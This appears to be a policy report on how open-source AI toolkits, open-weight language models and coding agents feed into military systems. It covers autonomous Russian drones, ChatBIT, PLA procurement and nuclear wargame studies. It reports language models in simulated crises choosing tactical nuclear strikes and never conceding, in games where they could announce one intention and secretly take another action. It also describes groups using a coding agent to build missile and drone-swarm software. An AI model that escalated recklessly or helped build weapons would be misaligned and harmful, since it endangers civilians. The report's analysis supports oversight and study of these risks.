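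In the V2U's best-known attack, in May 2025, seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked, according to CSIS. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets and even made decisions as a group. But an operator could have redirected them, since V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still contained modems. The case for full autonomy is much stronger for the V2Us recovered in October and November, which had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

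Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the V2U's ability to identify Ukrainian forces depends on how effectively its developers trained the models. A drone that selects targets without human help may therefore select them badly if its models were poorly trained.

The V2U also provides the most specific public link between open-source vision software and an autonomous weapon. According to CSIS, the drone reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 network, from the same Ultralytics family of models that a farmer might use to detect diseased wheat. This claim is second-hand and doesn't quite fit the rest of CSIS's description, which says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". A YOLO detector does assign objects to categories. The V2U may combine a detector with a simpler tracker, or one of the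 reports may be wrong. A published technical analysis of the recovered software could settle the question.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One, a Molniya, killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times) that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, it was then meant to choose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

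Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's Russia study, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April. Both statements can be true if those casualties were wounded rather than killed, or if the evidence about them was weaker.

Some of the physical evidence is solid. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two Russian drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a point-by-point summary of the investigation, adds that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. A person can't steer a drone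 in flight without a radio or a fibre-optic cable, so these findings make remote control very unlikely.

The hardware doesn't by itself prove that the drone could choose a target, because a drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates. The case that it could choose one depends on the software. Ukrainian officials said that the Russians had not encrypted the module, so experts could read the code and see which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. This is strong evidence if the officials described it accurately, but they have not released the code for others to check. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. However, its officials let foreign journalists examine the hardware and had reported similar wreckage before the attack.

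Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is also unclear whether the drone had picked a target when it exploded, since it hit a wall on its way to the station. The deaths may therefore have resulted from a navigation failure rather than a mistaken choice of target. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Even by that description, the drone fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if people set the category of target and the area and the drone selected the object.

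Nobody has publicly identified the vision software on the Zaporizhzhia drones. The Russian developers may well have started from a free detector, as the V2U's developers reportedly did, but the published evidence doesn't show it. The drones' use of an Nvidia Jetson, an ordinary commercial computer, doesn't establish that the software was open source, because Jetsons run closed software as well, including aboard the Vector reconnaissance drones that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine. Investigators could read the code because nobody had encrypted it, but whether it is open source depends on its licence. Nvidia says that it doesn't sell the module in Russia but that resellers make it widely available, a problem covered in the later section on export controls.

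The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that act without human involvement, because in effect they leave a machine to interpret the law. Some experts reply that weapons able to check what they are about to hit could be safer than shells and unguided bombs. Accurate recognition would have done little to protect civilians in the Zaporizhzhia attack. Local air-defence officials say Russia was aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the petrol station was serving only civilians, the order to attack it was unlawful, and better recognition of the propane tanks would have helped the drone carry it out.

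Ukraine is testing self-targeting systems too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were trying them in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. These systems are still experimental on both sides, and vision software is still used on a large scale only for the final approach to a target that a person has picked. The United States hasn't faced the same pressure from jamming, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that its drones also still need significant involvement from pilots, although their autonomy is improving.

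### Open robot foundation models

A detector identifies what is in an image, and other software turns its output into movement. A vision-language-action model does both, taking a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and producing movement commands for a robot.

OpenVLA, a robot-control model released in 2024 by researchers at Stanford and several other institutions, joins two image-processing networks to Meta's language model Llama 2. The researchers divided each dimension of a robot arm's movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token, the unit in which a language model produces text, so that the model could output a movement much as a chatbot outputs a word. They trained it on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations to predict the movements that tend to follow a given image and instruction.

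Two American companies, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence, offer well-known alternatives. Nvidia's GR00T models are mainly for humanoid robots. Physical Intelligence publishes openpi, a package containing its π0 and π0.5 models. It has shown its models folding laundry and tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. These tasks are difficult for a robot, but the company warns that its models may not work on machines different from its own.

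Robot-control models described as open have different licence terms. OpenVLA's code has a permissive MIT licence, but its weights inherit Llama 2's ban on military use. Openpi's code is under Apache 2.0, which contains no such ban. Nvidia also released the code of the first GR00T model under Apache 2.0, but put the weights under separate terms. A developer therefore has to check the licences for both the code and the weights of the exact version used.

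There is no well-documented case of a weapon running OpenVLA, openpi or GR00T. This is unsurprising because the models learned mostly from robot arms and hands, and strike drones don't need to grasp objects. Adapting one of the models to fly a drone would require recordings of drone flights, a new way of representing movements and a great deal of testing, and the result might be slower than a small detector connected to an autopilot. OpenVLA produced about six movements a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which would be too heavy and use too much power for a small drone. Military robots that handle bombs, load supplies or repair equipment look like a better fit. For now these models are much less ready for misuse than YOLO or ArduPilot, although better hardware and more varied training data could change that.

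### When larger models will fit on drones

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines when general-purpose models could take over more of a drone pilot's job. It defines contested environments as places where a drone can't count on an internet connection or a distant data centre. Small, narrow models are fast enough for flying but can't handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires. Larger models can reason about context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not been shown to perform reliably when conditions change.

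More capable models also need heavier, costlier chips that use more power. GovAI therefore expects armed forces to put sophisticated autonomy first on a few large, expensive aircraft, or on remote computers that drones contact by radio. Cheap mass-produced drones would have more limited abilities. Using remote computers would again leave drones dependent on a radio link that an enemy can jam, a weakness that onboard AI was meant to remove.

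Memory is the third limit. The most capable models are too big for any computer that most drones could carry, but developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models. If that trend and current hardware limits hold, GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model that matches today's best systems. Counting from publication, that means late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest.

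The estimate covers only whether a model fits on a drone. The model might still take too long to respond, or make poor decisions in smoke and rain. But armed forces may not wait for models that match a good pilot. GovAI expects them to field less robust systems, especially for tasks without lethal force and in areas without civilians or friendly troops. The attacks in Zaporizhzhia suggest that some forces will not limit these systems to such areas.

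GovAI's most contentious argument is that, for armed machines, the Pentagon might have to choose between Chinese open-weight models, which could contain hidden vulnerabilities, and weaker American ones. The leading American companies keep their weights private and add safeguards against misuse, so a military developer can't retrain their models on classified or battlefield data. The companies also have little commercial reason to make models small enough for a drone, and may fear that an enemy would recover the weights from a wreck. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese.

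GovAI advises American developers to consider supporting military drone autonomy. They could give vetted defence firms access to less restricted coding tools and build compact models for the armed forces to buy. GovAI also wants the Pentagon to test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh conditions, and to keep training large numbers of pilots. It acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous weapons, but asks companies to weigh them against the risk of leaving the US military dependent on worse or less trustworthy models.

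The value of this advice depends partly on how much a larger model would improve a weapon. The autonomous drones in Ukraine seem to use narrow vision systems, so a company does nothing to stop them by declining to build a compact general-purpose model. Its refusal would matter more if future drones needed to understand orders, recognise surrendering soldiers or tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. These abilities could prevent some unlawful attacks, but they could also lead commanders to send autonomous weapons where they would now insist on a pilot.

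GovAI recommends vetted access and military sales, and does not ask American companies to publish drone models for everyone. If an American company published a capable model small enough for a drone, the Pentagon would no longer need a Chinese one, but Russian drone makers could download it the same day. According to CSIS, Russian developers already build government and military applications on open-weight models from the United States (Llama), France (Mistral) and China (Qwen and DeepSeek).

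## Decision-making toolkits and language models in military planning

Planning software usually runs in an office or headquarters, where weight, battery life and jamming matter much less than aboard a drone. Armed forces have shown interest in using openly released reinforcement-learning toolkits for this work, as well as open-weight language models that translate, summarise or answer questions about documents. Most of the public evidence consists of research papers, patents and requests to suppliers, so it is better evidence of what armed forces want than of what they use.

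### One algorithm for vans and aircraft

*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which a decision-maker, called the agent, acts on an environment based on its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

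A toolkit such as Stable-Baselines3 supplies the learning algorithm, which the user connects to an environment they supply, usually a simulator, through a standard interface called Gym (Gymnasium in its current version). The interface's two main commands are "reset", which starts a new attempt, and "step", which carries out an action and returns the new state and the reward.

Suppose a delivery company has three vans to divide between a northern and a southern district. In the north, one van delivers 6 parcels on time, two deliver 8 and three deliver 9. In the south, the figures are 5, 9 and 10. The agent has four possible actions and starts with an estimated value of 0 for each. Whenever it tries an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way, say half, towards the reward it received. Sending two vans north and one south gives a reward of 13, so the estimate rises to 6.5 after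 the first try, to 9.75 after the second, and closer to 13 with each further try. The agent also has to keep trying the alternatives, or it would settle for the first decent result. Eventually it learns to send one van north and two south, which gives a reward of 15.

In a military version of this example, the vans are patrol aircraft, the districts are sectors and the parcels are detected intruders. The southern sector is dangerous, so the designer subtracts 3 points for each aircraft sent there.

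| Sent north | Sent south | Reward with vans | Reward with aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The agent now learns to send two aircraft north and one south. The learning code is identical, because it receives only the number of an action and the reward that followed.

In most real problems, today's choice also affects tomorrow's options. A van on a long trip may not be back by morning. Q-learning, an early method, handles this by adding the value of what comes next:

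Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and α is the size of the correction (one half in the example). The term with "max" is the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values. The same method can train a warehouse dispatcher, a player of a strategy game or a simulated fighter pilot, because the formula is not specific to any of these tasks. To use a toolkit for military purposes, someone has to write an environment that resembles combat and a reward that reflects what a commander wants.

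### From open flight simulators to air-combat research

Open flight simulators already provide part of such an environment. The best-known case is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory extended a public Gym environment, written for flying one aircraft, to several F-16s. The flight physics came from JSBSim, an open-source simulator.

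Pope and colleagues, most of whom worked for the arms company Lockheed Martin, trained three specialised policies and a fourth that switched between them as the fight developed. Their agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work as preparation for a programme that was to end with full-size aircraft in flight, but the agent was a contest entry and flew only in simulation.

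Researchers have continued to publish in this field. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses JSBSim, for dogfights between teams of mixed aircraft. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes with public code from IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions its author's work within the Air Force. For ground warfare, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) surveys work that uses the strategy game StarCraft II, as well as an air-defence simulation built with the Unreal game engine, in which the trained agent won more often than human experts did.

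A Chinese release from August 2026 is packaged more fully for others to use. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is an open environment for long-range air combat, with American fighters, weapons, scripted opponents and ready-made connections to machine-learning libraries. Sun is at a civilian university in Beijing, and Tan is at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The simulator runs one-on-one fights 104 times faster than real time, so an agent can gain over three months of flying time in a day. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, then tested it in four other aircraft after adapting the software that turns its commands into control movements. It won 45.5% of those fights on average. Some of what it learned evidently carried over, but a policy that wins fewer than half its simulated fights is not ready for service.

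BVR Sim is much closer to military use than Stable-Baselines3 because it already includes a combat environment and rewards. It probably adds little for a large air force, which can build simulators from classified data on real aircraft. It probably helps students and small laboratories more.

China also has general-purpose toolkits. The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened its decision-making platform, OpenDILab, to the public in July 2021. Its core library, *DI-engine* (2024), offers dozens of algorithms under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The library's listed applications include driving, traffic lights, biological sequences and StarCraft II, but none is military apart from the game's fictional battles. It also contains MAPPO and HAPPO, two methods for training teams of agents that Sun and Tan also used, but they ran them through other libraries. A shared algorithm is not evidence of shared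 code, let alone of a military customer. Military use can't be ruled out either, because anyone can install DI-engine with one command without telling the laboratory.

### What simulators and rewards leave out

The machine had a large advantage in its 5–0 win. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor errors. A real aircraft would have to estimate these from radar and cameras, which can lose or mislocate a target. Training without sensor errors gives a policy no incentive to allow for them.

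BVR Sim simplifies a different part of the problem. The policy decides when to fire, but the simulator's rules pick the target and the weapon. The aircraft in its scenarios belong to a red or a blue team, so an agent trained there gets no practice at telling a bomber from an airliner. An air force would need to add that judgement, which is arguably harder than the flying, before it could lawfully use such a policy.

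Badly chosen rewards cause another kind of failure. Without the 3-point penalty in the patrol example, the agent would send two aircraft into the dangerous sector, which would be the correct choice under its reward. A reward can also be so rare that the agent never finds it. In the AlphaDogfight environment, an agent scored only by damaging its opponent, which an agent hardly ever manages early in training, so Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for flying that experts considered useful. Each added reward is a guess about what leads to victory, and an agent may collect these rewards instead of winning.

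Sun and Tan's reward has many such parts, including survival, safe altitude and a penalty for duplicate missile launches, and a user can switch off any of them by setting its weight to zero. An air force with cheap drones might switch off the survival part on purpose, while another might get equally reckless behaviour by mistakenly setting its weight too low. If no part of the reward counts harm to civilians, training gives the agent no incentive to avoid it.

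### ChatBIT

Language models became part of this debate in November 2024, when the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang) described a Chinese paper published that June. The paper's six authors included researchers from two civilian universities and from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They adapted one of Meta's Llama models into "ChatBIT", a system for military dialogue and question answering.

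The researchers took a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Accounts differ on which version of Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The version matters mainly because it determines which of Meta's terms applied.

The fullest description of the results comes from Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, a civilian chatbot also derived from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words of a model's answer with those of a reference answer. In the paper's examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a more in-depth answer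 to a question about measuring the effectiveness of weapons.

The paper showed that extra training on military text made a small model better at answering military questions, as one would expect. It did not show that the answers were reliable enough for an officer to act on, because BLEU and ROUGE reward matching words, and an answer that names the wrong brigade can match nearly all of them. The claim of about 90% of GPT-4's capability refers to Vicuna's reported performance, not ChatBIT's. The paper presented planning and command decisions as future uses and did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. It also warned that current language models invent too much to be used directly for intelligence from public sources.

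Cheung writes, less cautiously, that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities, but for ChatBIT the evidence is the developers' own demonstrations. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, was too dismissive when she called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train other models. ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained on an enormous body of text, and further training of this kind needs far less. The small dataset limits how much military knowledge the model could have gained, but it doesn't make the approach implausible.

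Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised, but it could do little to enforce its ban on military use because anyone could copy the files.

Researchers at the Chinese aircraft and arms maker AVIC had Llama 2 set the overall strategy for electronic warfare in a simulated air battle, while reinforcement-learning agents made the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score by about 25–31%. The researchers chose the reward themselves and measured it in a simulator, so the result has both of the weaknesses described above. Researchers at NORINCO, a Chinese maker of weapons for ground forces, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

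### Chinese tenders and American permission

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and soon became the most visible supplier in Chinese military records. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry by late May, the first dating from February. One document can contain several references, so the number of separate projects is smaller.

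Tenders from the following months are more specific. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents collected at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate text, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. The PLA also sought DeepSeek models for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, a cyber training range and propaganda work. A PLA laboratory requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained, in which case Meta's work reached the laboratory through a Chinese company.

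McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is deploying such models, but their documents show only that units asked for them. A tender can fail, and a delivered system can sit unused. Patent applications likewise describe designs without proving that they work. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, is the first-named inventor on a December 2024 application that mentions Llama, Qwen and other open models. It describes a way to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. A NORINCO institute applied to patent a model, adapted from the Chinese ChatGLM, that would support every stage of intelligence work.

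The best evidence of delivery comes from TRS, a Chinese data company, which stated in its 2024 annual report that customers for its DeepSeek-based intelligence model included the PLA's National Defense University and its National University of Defense Technology. Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate how well such products perform. They have less reason to invent named customers, so TRS's statement about who bought the model is more credible than claims about its performance.

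PLA writers also have doubts. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. In August 2024, an article in the PLA's official newspaper compared large models to encyclopedias, which can't replace up-to-date intelligence. Haver leaves open how far the PLA will go in using large models.

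Public evidence of American use of Llama is thin by comparison. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, notes that Meta changed its policy in November 2024, the month of the ChatBIT report, to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence. She also writes that the Pentagon has explored military applications of open models with American technology companies. The policy change removed a legal obstacle for American contractors that the Chinese researchers had apparently ignored, but it doesn't show how much anyone has used the model.

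### Language models in simulated crises

Advising a commander is much riskier than summarising a website. Several research groups have tested language models as advisers in wargames, but never in a working headquarters. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The number and aggressiveness of the actions a model chose depended on whether it was asked to state a team's actions directly or to write out the team's discussion first. This sensitivity to instructions makes a model hard to trust as an adviser, even if it agrees with the experts on average.

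In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a drastic but lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

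GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it look restrained, even passive.

No model used any of the eight available actions that ranged from a minor concession to surrender in any of the 21 games. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, since every game ended with a winner and a loser. No human players faced the same scenarios for comparison.

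All three of Payne's models are closed. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including open-weight ones such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which seeks American defence business. Their 151 scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as crises. They put each version of a question to each model five times, shuffling the answer options.

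In crises, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in under 2% of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use one in 8–22%. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ and the models sometimes cited them.

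The inconsistency is harder to excuse. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. For DeepSeek, the model that PLA units keep requesting, the figure was 25%, and on 42% of questions its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asked once could not tell from the answer that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows random variation. A stricter setting would probably have made the models more consistent, but it would not necessarily have improved their advice. Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also recommended nuclear use most often.

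One of the two nuclear studies found nuclear strikes in most games and the other found almost none, partly because they count strikes differently. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a single strike was enough to count the whole game. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing a strike on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games. That is still far below 64–86%, so extended contests with an opponent who escalates, or Payne's particular scenarios, seem to make models more likely to choose a strike than isolated questions do. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the danger of using a model throughout a crisis. They also omit sensible replies. When Jensen and colleagues offered "none of the above" in some arms-control questions, every model that chose it proposed conditional cooperation.

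Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. None of these experiments conflicts with those statements, but a person in control may still rely on a summary or list of options that a model wrote.

### Training data and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that ordinary commercial models may spread military capability even before anyone adapts them for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

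They think policymakers have focused too much on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little on its existing military uses in surveillance and target selection. Choosing people as targets depends on personal data. Commercial models are trained on enormous amounts of it, scraped from websites or bought from brokers, and attackers can sometimes recover parts of the training data by querying a model. They therefore see commercial models as a link between data collected for advertising or search and military target lists. As a precedent, they cite Lavender and two other Israeli systems that used personal data in Gaza, where they say the systems' errors contributed to a high civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three was a general-purpose commercial model.

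They therefore argue that withholding a model's weights does little good, because an adversary can query a closed model as well as an open one and can train a copy on its answers. They would rather keep personal data out of commercial training sets and separate military models from commercial ones. Events since 2024 support part of this argument. According to McFaul and Bresnick, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained models on the output of American ones, and some of the PLA patent applications that Haver examined mention ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights are not public.

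The claim about targeting is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues give no case in which an armed force found a target through personal data stored in a commercial model, and such data would often be a poor basis for an attack. A model may contain someone's employer and home town, but targeting requires the person's current location, for which phone records or a data broker would be far more useful. In their own example of smart glasses that identify strangers, a face-recognition service found the web pages and the language model only extracted the name and job. The model added the ability to process fresh data quickly, which it would still have if its developers had removed every private detail from the training set.

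Withholding weights is also more effective than Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge. The provider of a closed model can close a user's account or refuse requests, including requests to retrain the model. The ChatBIT researchers had the weights, so they didn't need anyone's cooperation to retrain the model.

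## AI coding agents and the cost of adapting open toolkits

Adapting an open toolkit to a new machine has usually required engineers who understand both. Fitting ZIR's target-recognition module to a new type of drone, for example, can take up to a month. Coding agents can now do much of this kind of work. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a project's files, write and run code, and revise the code when it produces errors. Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, is a well-known example.

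### What an agent saves

The clearest comparison of working time with and without AI comes from a civilian drone project. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, had AI models write a control station for a drone running ArduPilot. The program lets a pilot use a web browser to see the drone on a map, send it to a point, land it or call it home. Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, typed requests and pasted in error messages, but wrote no code himself. The project took about 100 hours, many of which he spent waiting for the models to respond. He estimates that he and his students had earlier spent 2,000 hours writing a very similar program by hand.

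The real time saving was probably less than twentyfold. Burke estimated the 2,000 hours from course credits, and six undergraduates accounted for more than half of them. The older program also had user accounts and a database meant for controlling many drones, which the AI-written one lacked. And Burke knew from the first project what he wanted from the second. But even a fivefold saving would reduce a year's work to about ten weeks.

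People who adapt an autopilot don't need to rewrite it. In Burke's project, ArduPilot already kept the drone stable, and the AI wrote about 10,000 lines of code that exchanged messages with it. In summer 2025, Burke thought that writing a full autopilot, about a million lines of code, was beyond AI, though models have improved a great deal since then. The agent was useful partly because the hardest software was already free to download.

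Agents seem to help most with connecting software to unfamiliar hardware. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight company researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it on the tasks both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The sample was very small, with only two teams on one day, though the hint probably narrowed the gap between them.

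Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still couldn't control the robot finely enough to bring the ball back. The robot was a finished commercial product, which is easier to integrate with than a home-made machine.

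### Code released years ago

A roboticist who published code in 2015 could reasonably assume that anyone turning it into a weapon would need skilled programmers. AI coding agents have made that assumption much weaker, even for code that hasn't changed since. How easily code can be misused therefore depends on users' tools as well as on the release itself, and it can increase long after publication. A laboratory that correctly judged the risk of a release in 2020 may find that its judgement no longer holds and that it cannot recall the copies.

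Coding agents have probably made the most difference for code that was public but hard to use. An agent can often work out what an undocumented function does by reading and running it, so poor documentation offers less protection than it did. ArduPilot never had much of that protection because it has manuals and a large community. This is an inference from how agents work. It could be tested directly by giving agents a set of abandoned robotics projects and measuring how long they take to get each one running on a new machine.

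Cheaper adaptation helps a Ukrainian workshop or a maker of crop sprayers as much as it helps a criminal. Most of the cost of physical testing remains. In one of Burke's test flights the drone did not take off when commanded, and in another its position on the map did not update. He flew over a large empty field with a second remote control ready, because nobody had checked the code line by line.

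### The rocket programme in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on 10 September, describes six cases in which people used Claude for work related to conventional weapons. One involved a group in northern Yemen with programmes for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, for tasks that included adapting an open-source autopilot to the kind of computer the rocket used. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

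The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, since within hours it asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, because rockets can fail for many reasons unrelated to software.

Anthropic could see the group's work with Claude but had only a limited view of the wider weapons programme, and it didn't name the group. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that the report means the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, and CNN drew a similar conclusion. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) refers only to users in Houthi territory. All three rely on Anthropic's account, so they don't independently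 confirm what happened.

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an essay by Akash Shah for a research network on extremism and technology, treats the group as Houthi. Shah calls this the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of a non-state group replacing an engineering team with a commercial coding agent to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles. This claim goes further than the evidence. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and hardware expertise, so Claude replaced only the programmers. The only known test was of a rocket and seems to have failed, so there is also no sign yet of better precision or range.

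If the group was Houthi, a range of 2,000 kilometres would not be new either. XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, reports that the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, and that they make many of their weapons in Yemen from smuggled and imported parts. They would more likely benefit from being able to write and change guidance software without outside specialists.

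Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group. By then, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could keep using the toolkit after the ban.

### The drone swarm in Russia

In another case, a team in Russia began work in May 2026 on a swarm of first-person-view attack drones. The team used Claude to write software for coordinating the drones, recognising targets and guiding the final approach. A small language model aboard each drone was meant to decide whether to attack, observe or return. According to Anthropic, the team designed the system to select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision, which would make it an autonomous weapon if it worked as designed.

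The team trained its recognition software on footage of the war in Ukraine. It tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, which is far short of flying a swarm. The role of open toolkits is clearer in the Yemeni case, where Claude worked directly on an open autopilot.

Anthropic assesses that this was a small, specialised freelance team, not a state organisation. Of the nine accounts it connected to the team, eight did only ordinary freelance work. The team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian bodies, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative, but Anthropic could not verify this.

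GNET presents the Yemeni and Russian cases as two unrelated non-state groups that used AI to make up for a shortage of skilled people, and expects others to follow. If the funding claims are true, the Russian team was more like a small defence contractor, which would weaken that argument. Two cases also can't show how common this use of AI is, especially since Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel and says they are not typical.

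In a third case, a researcher in China, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. The researcher also connected the software to a separate model on an internal network. A ban on Claude accounts would not affect that model.

### Tests on simulated drones

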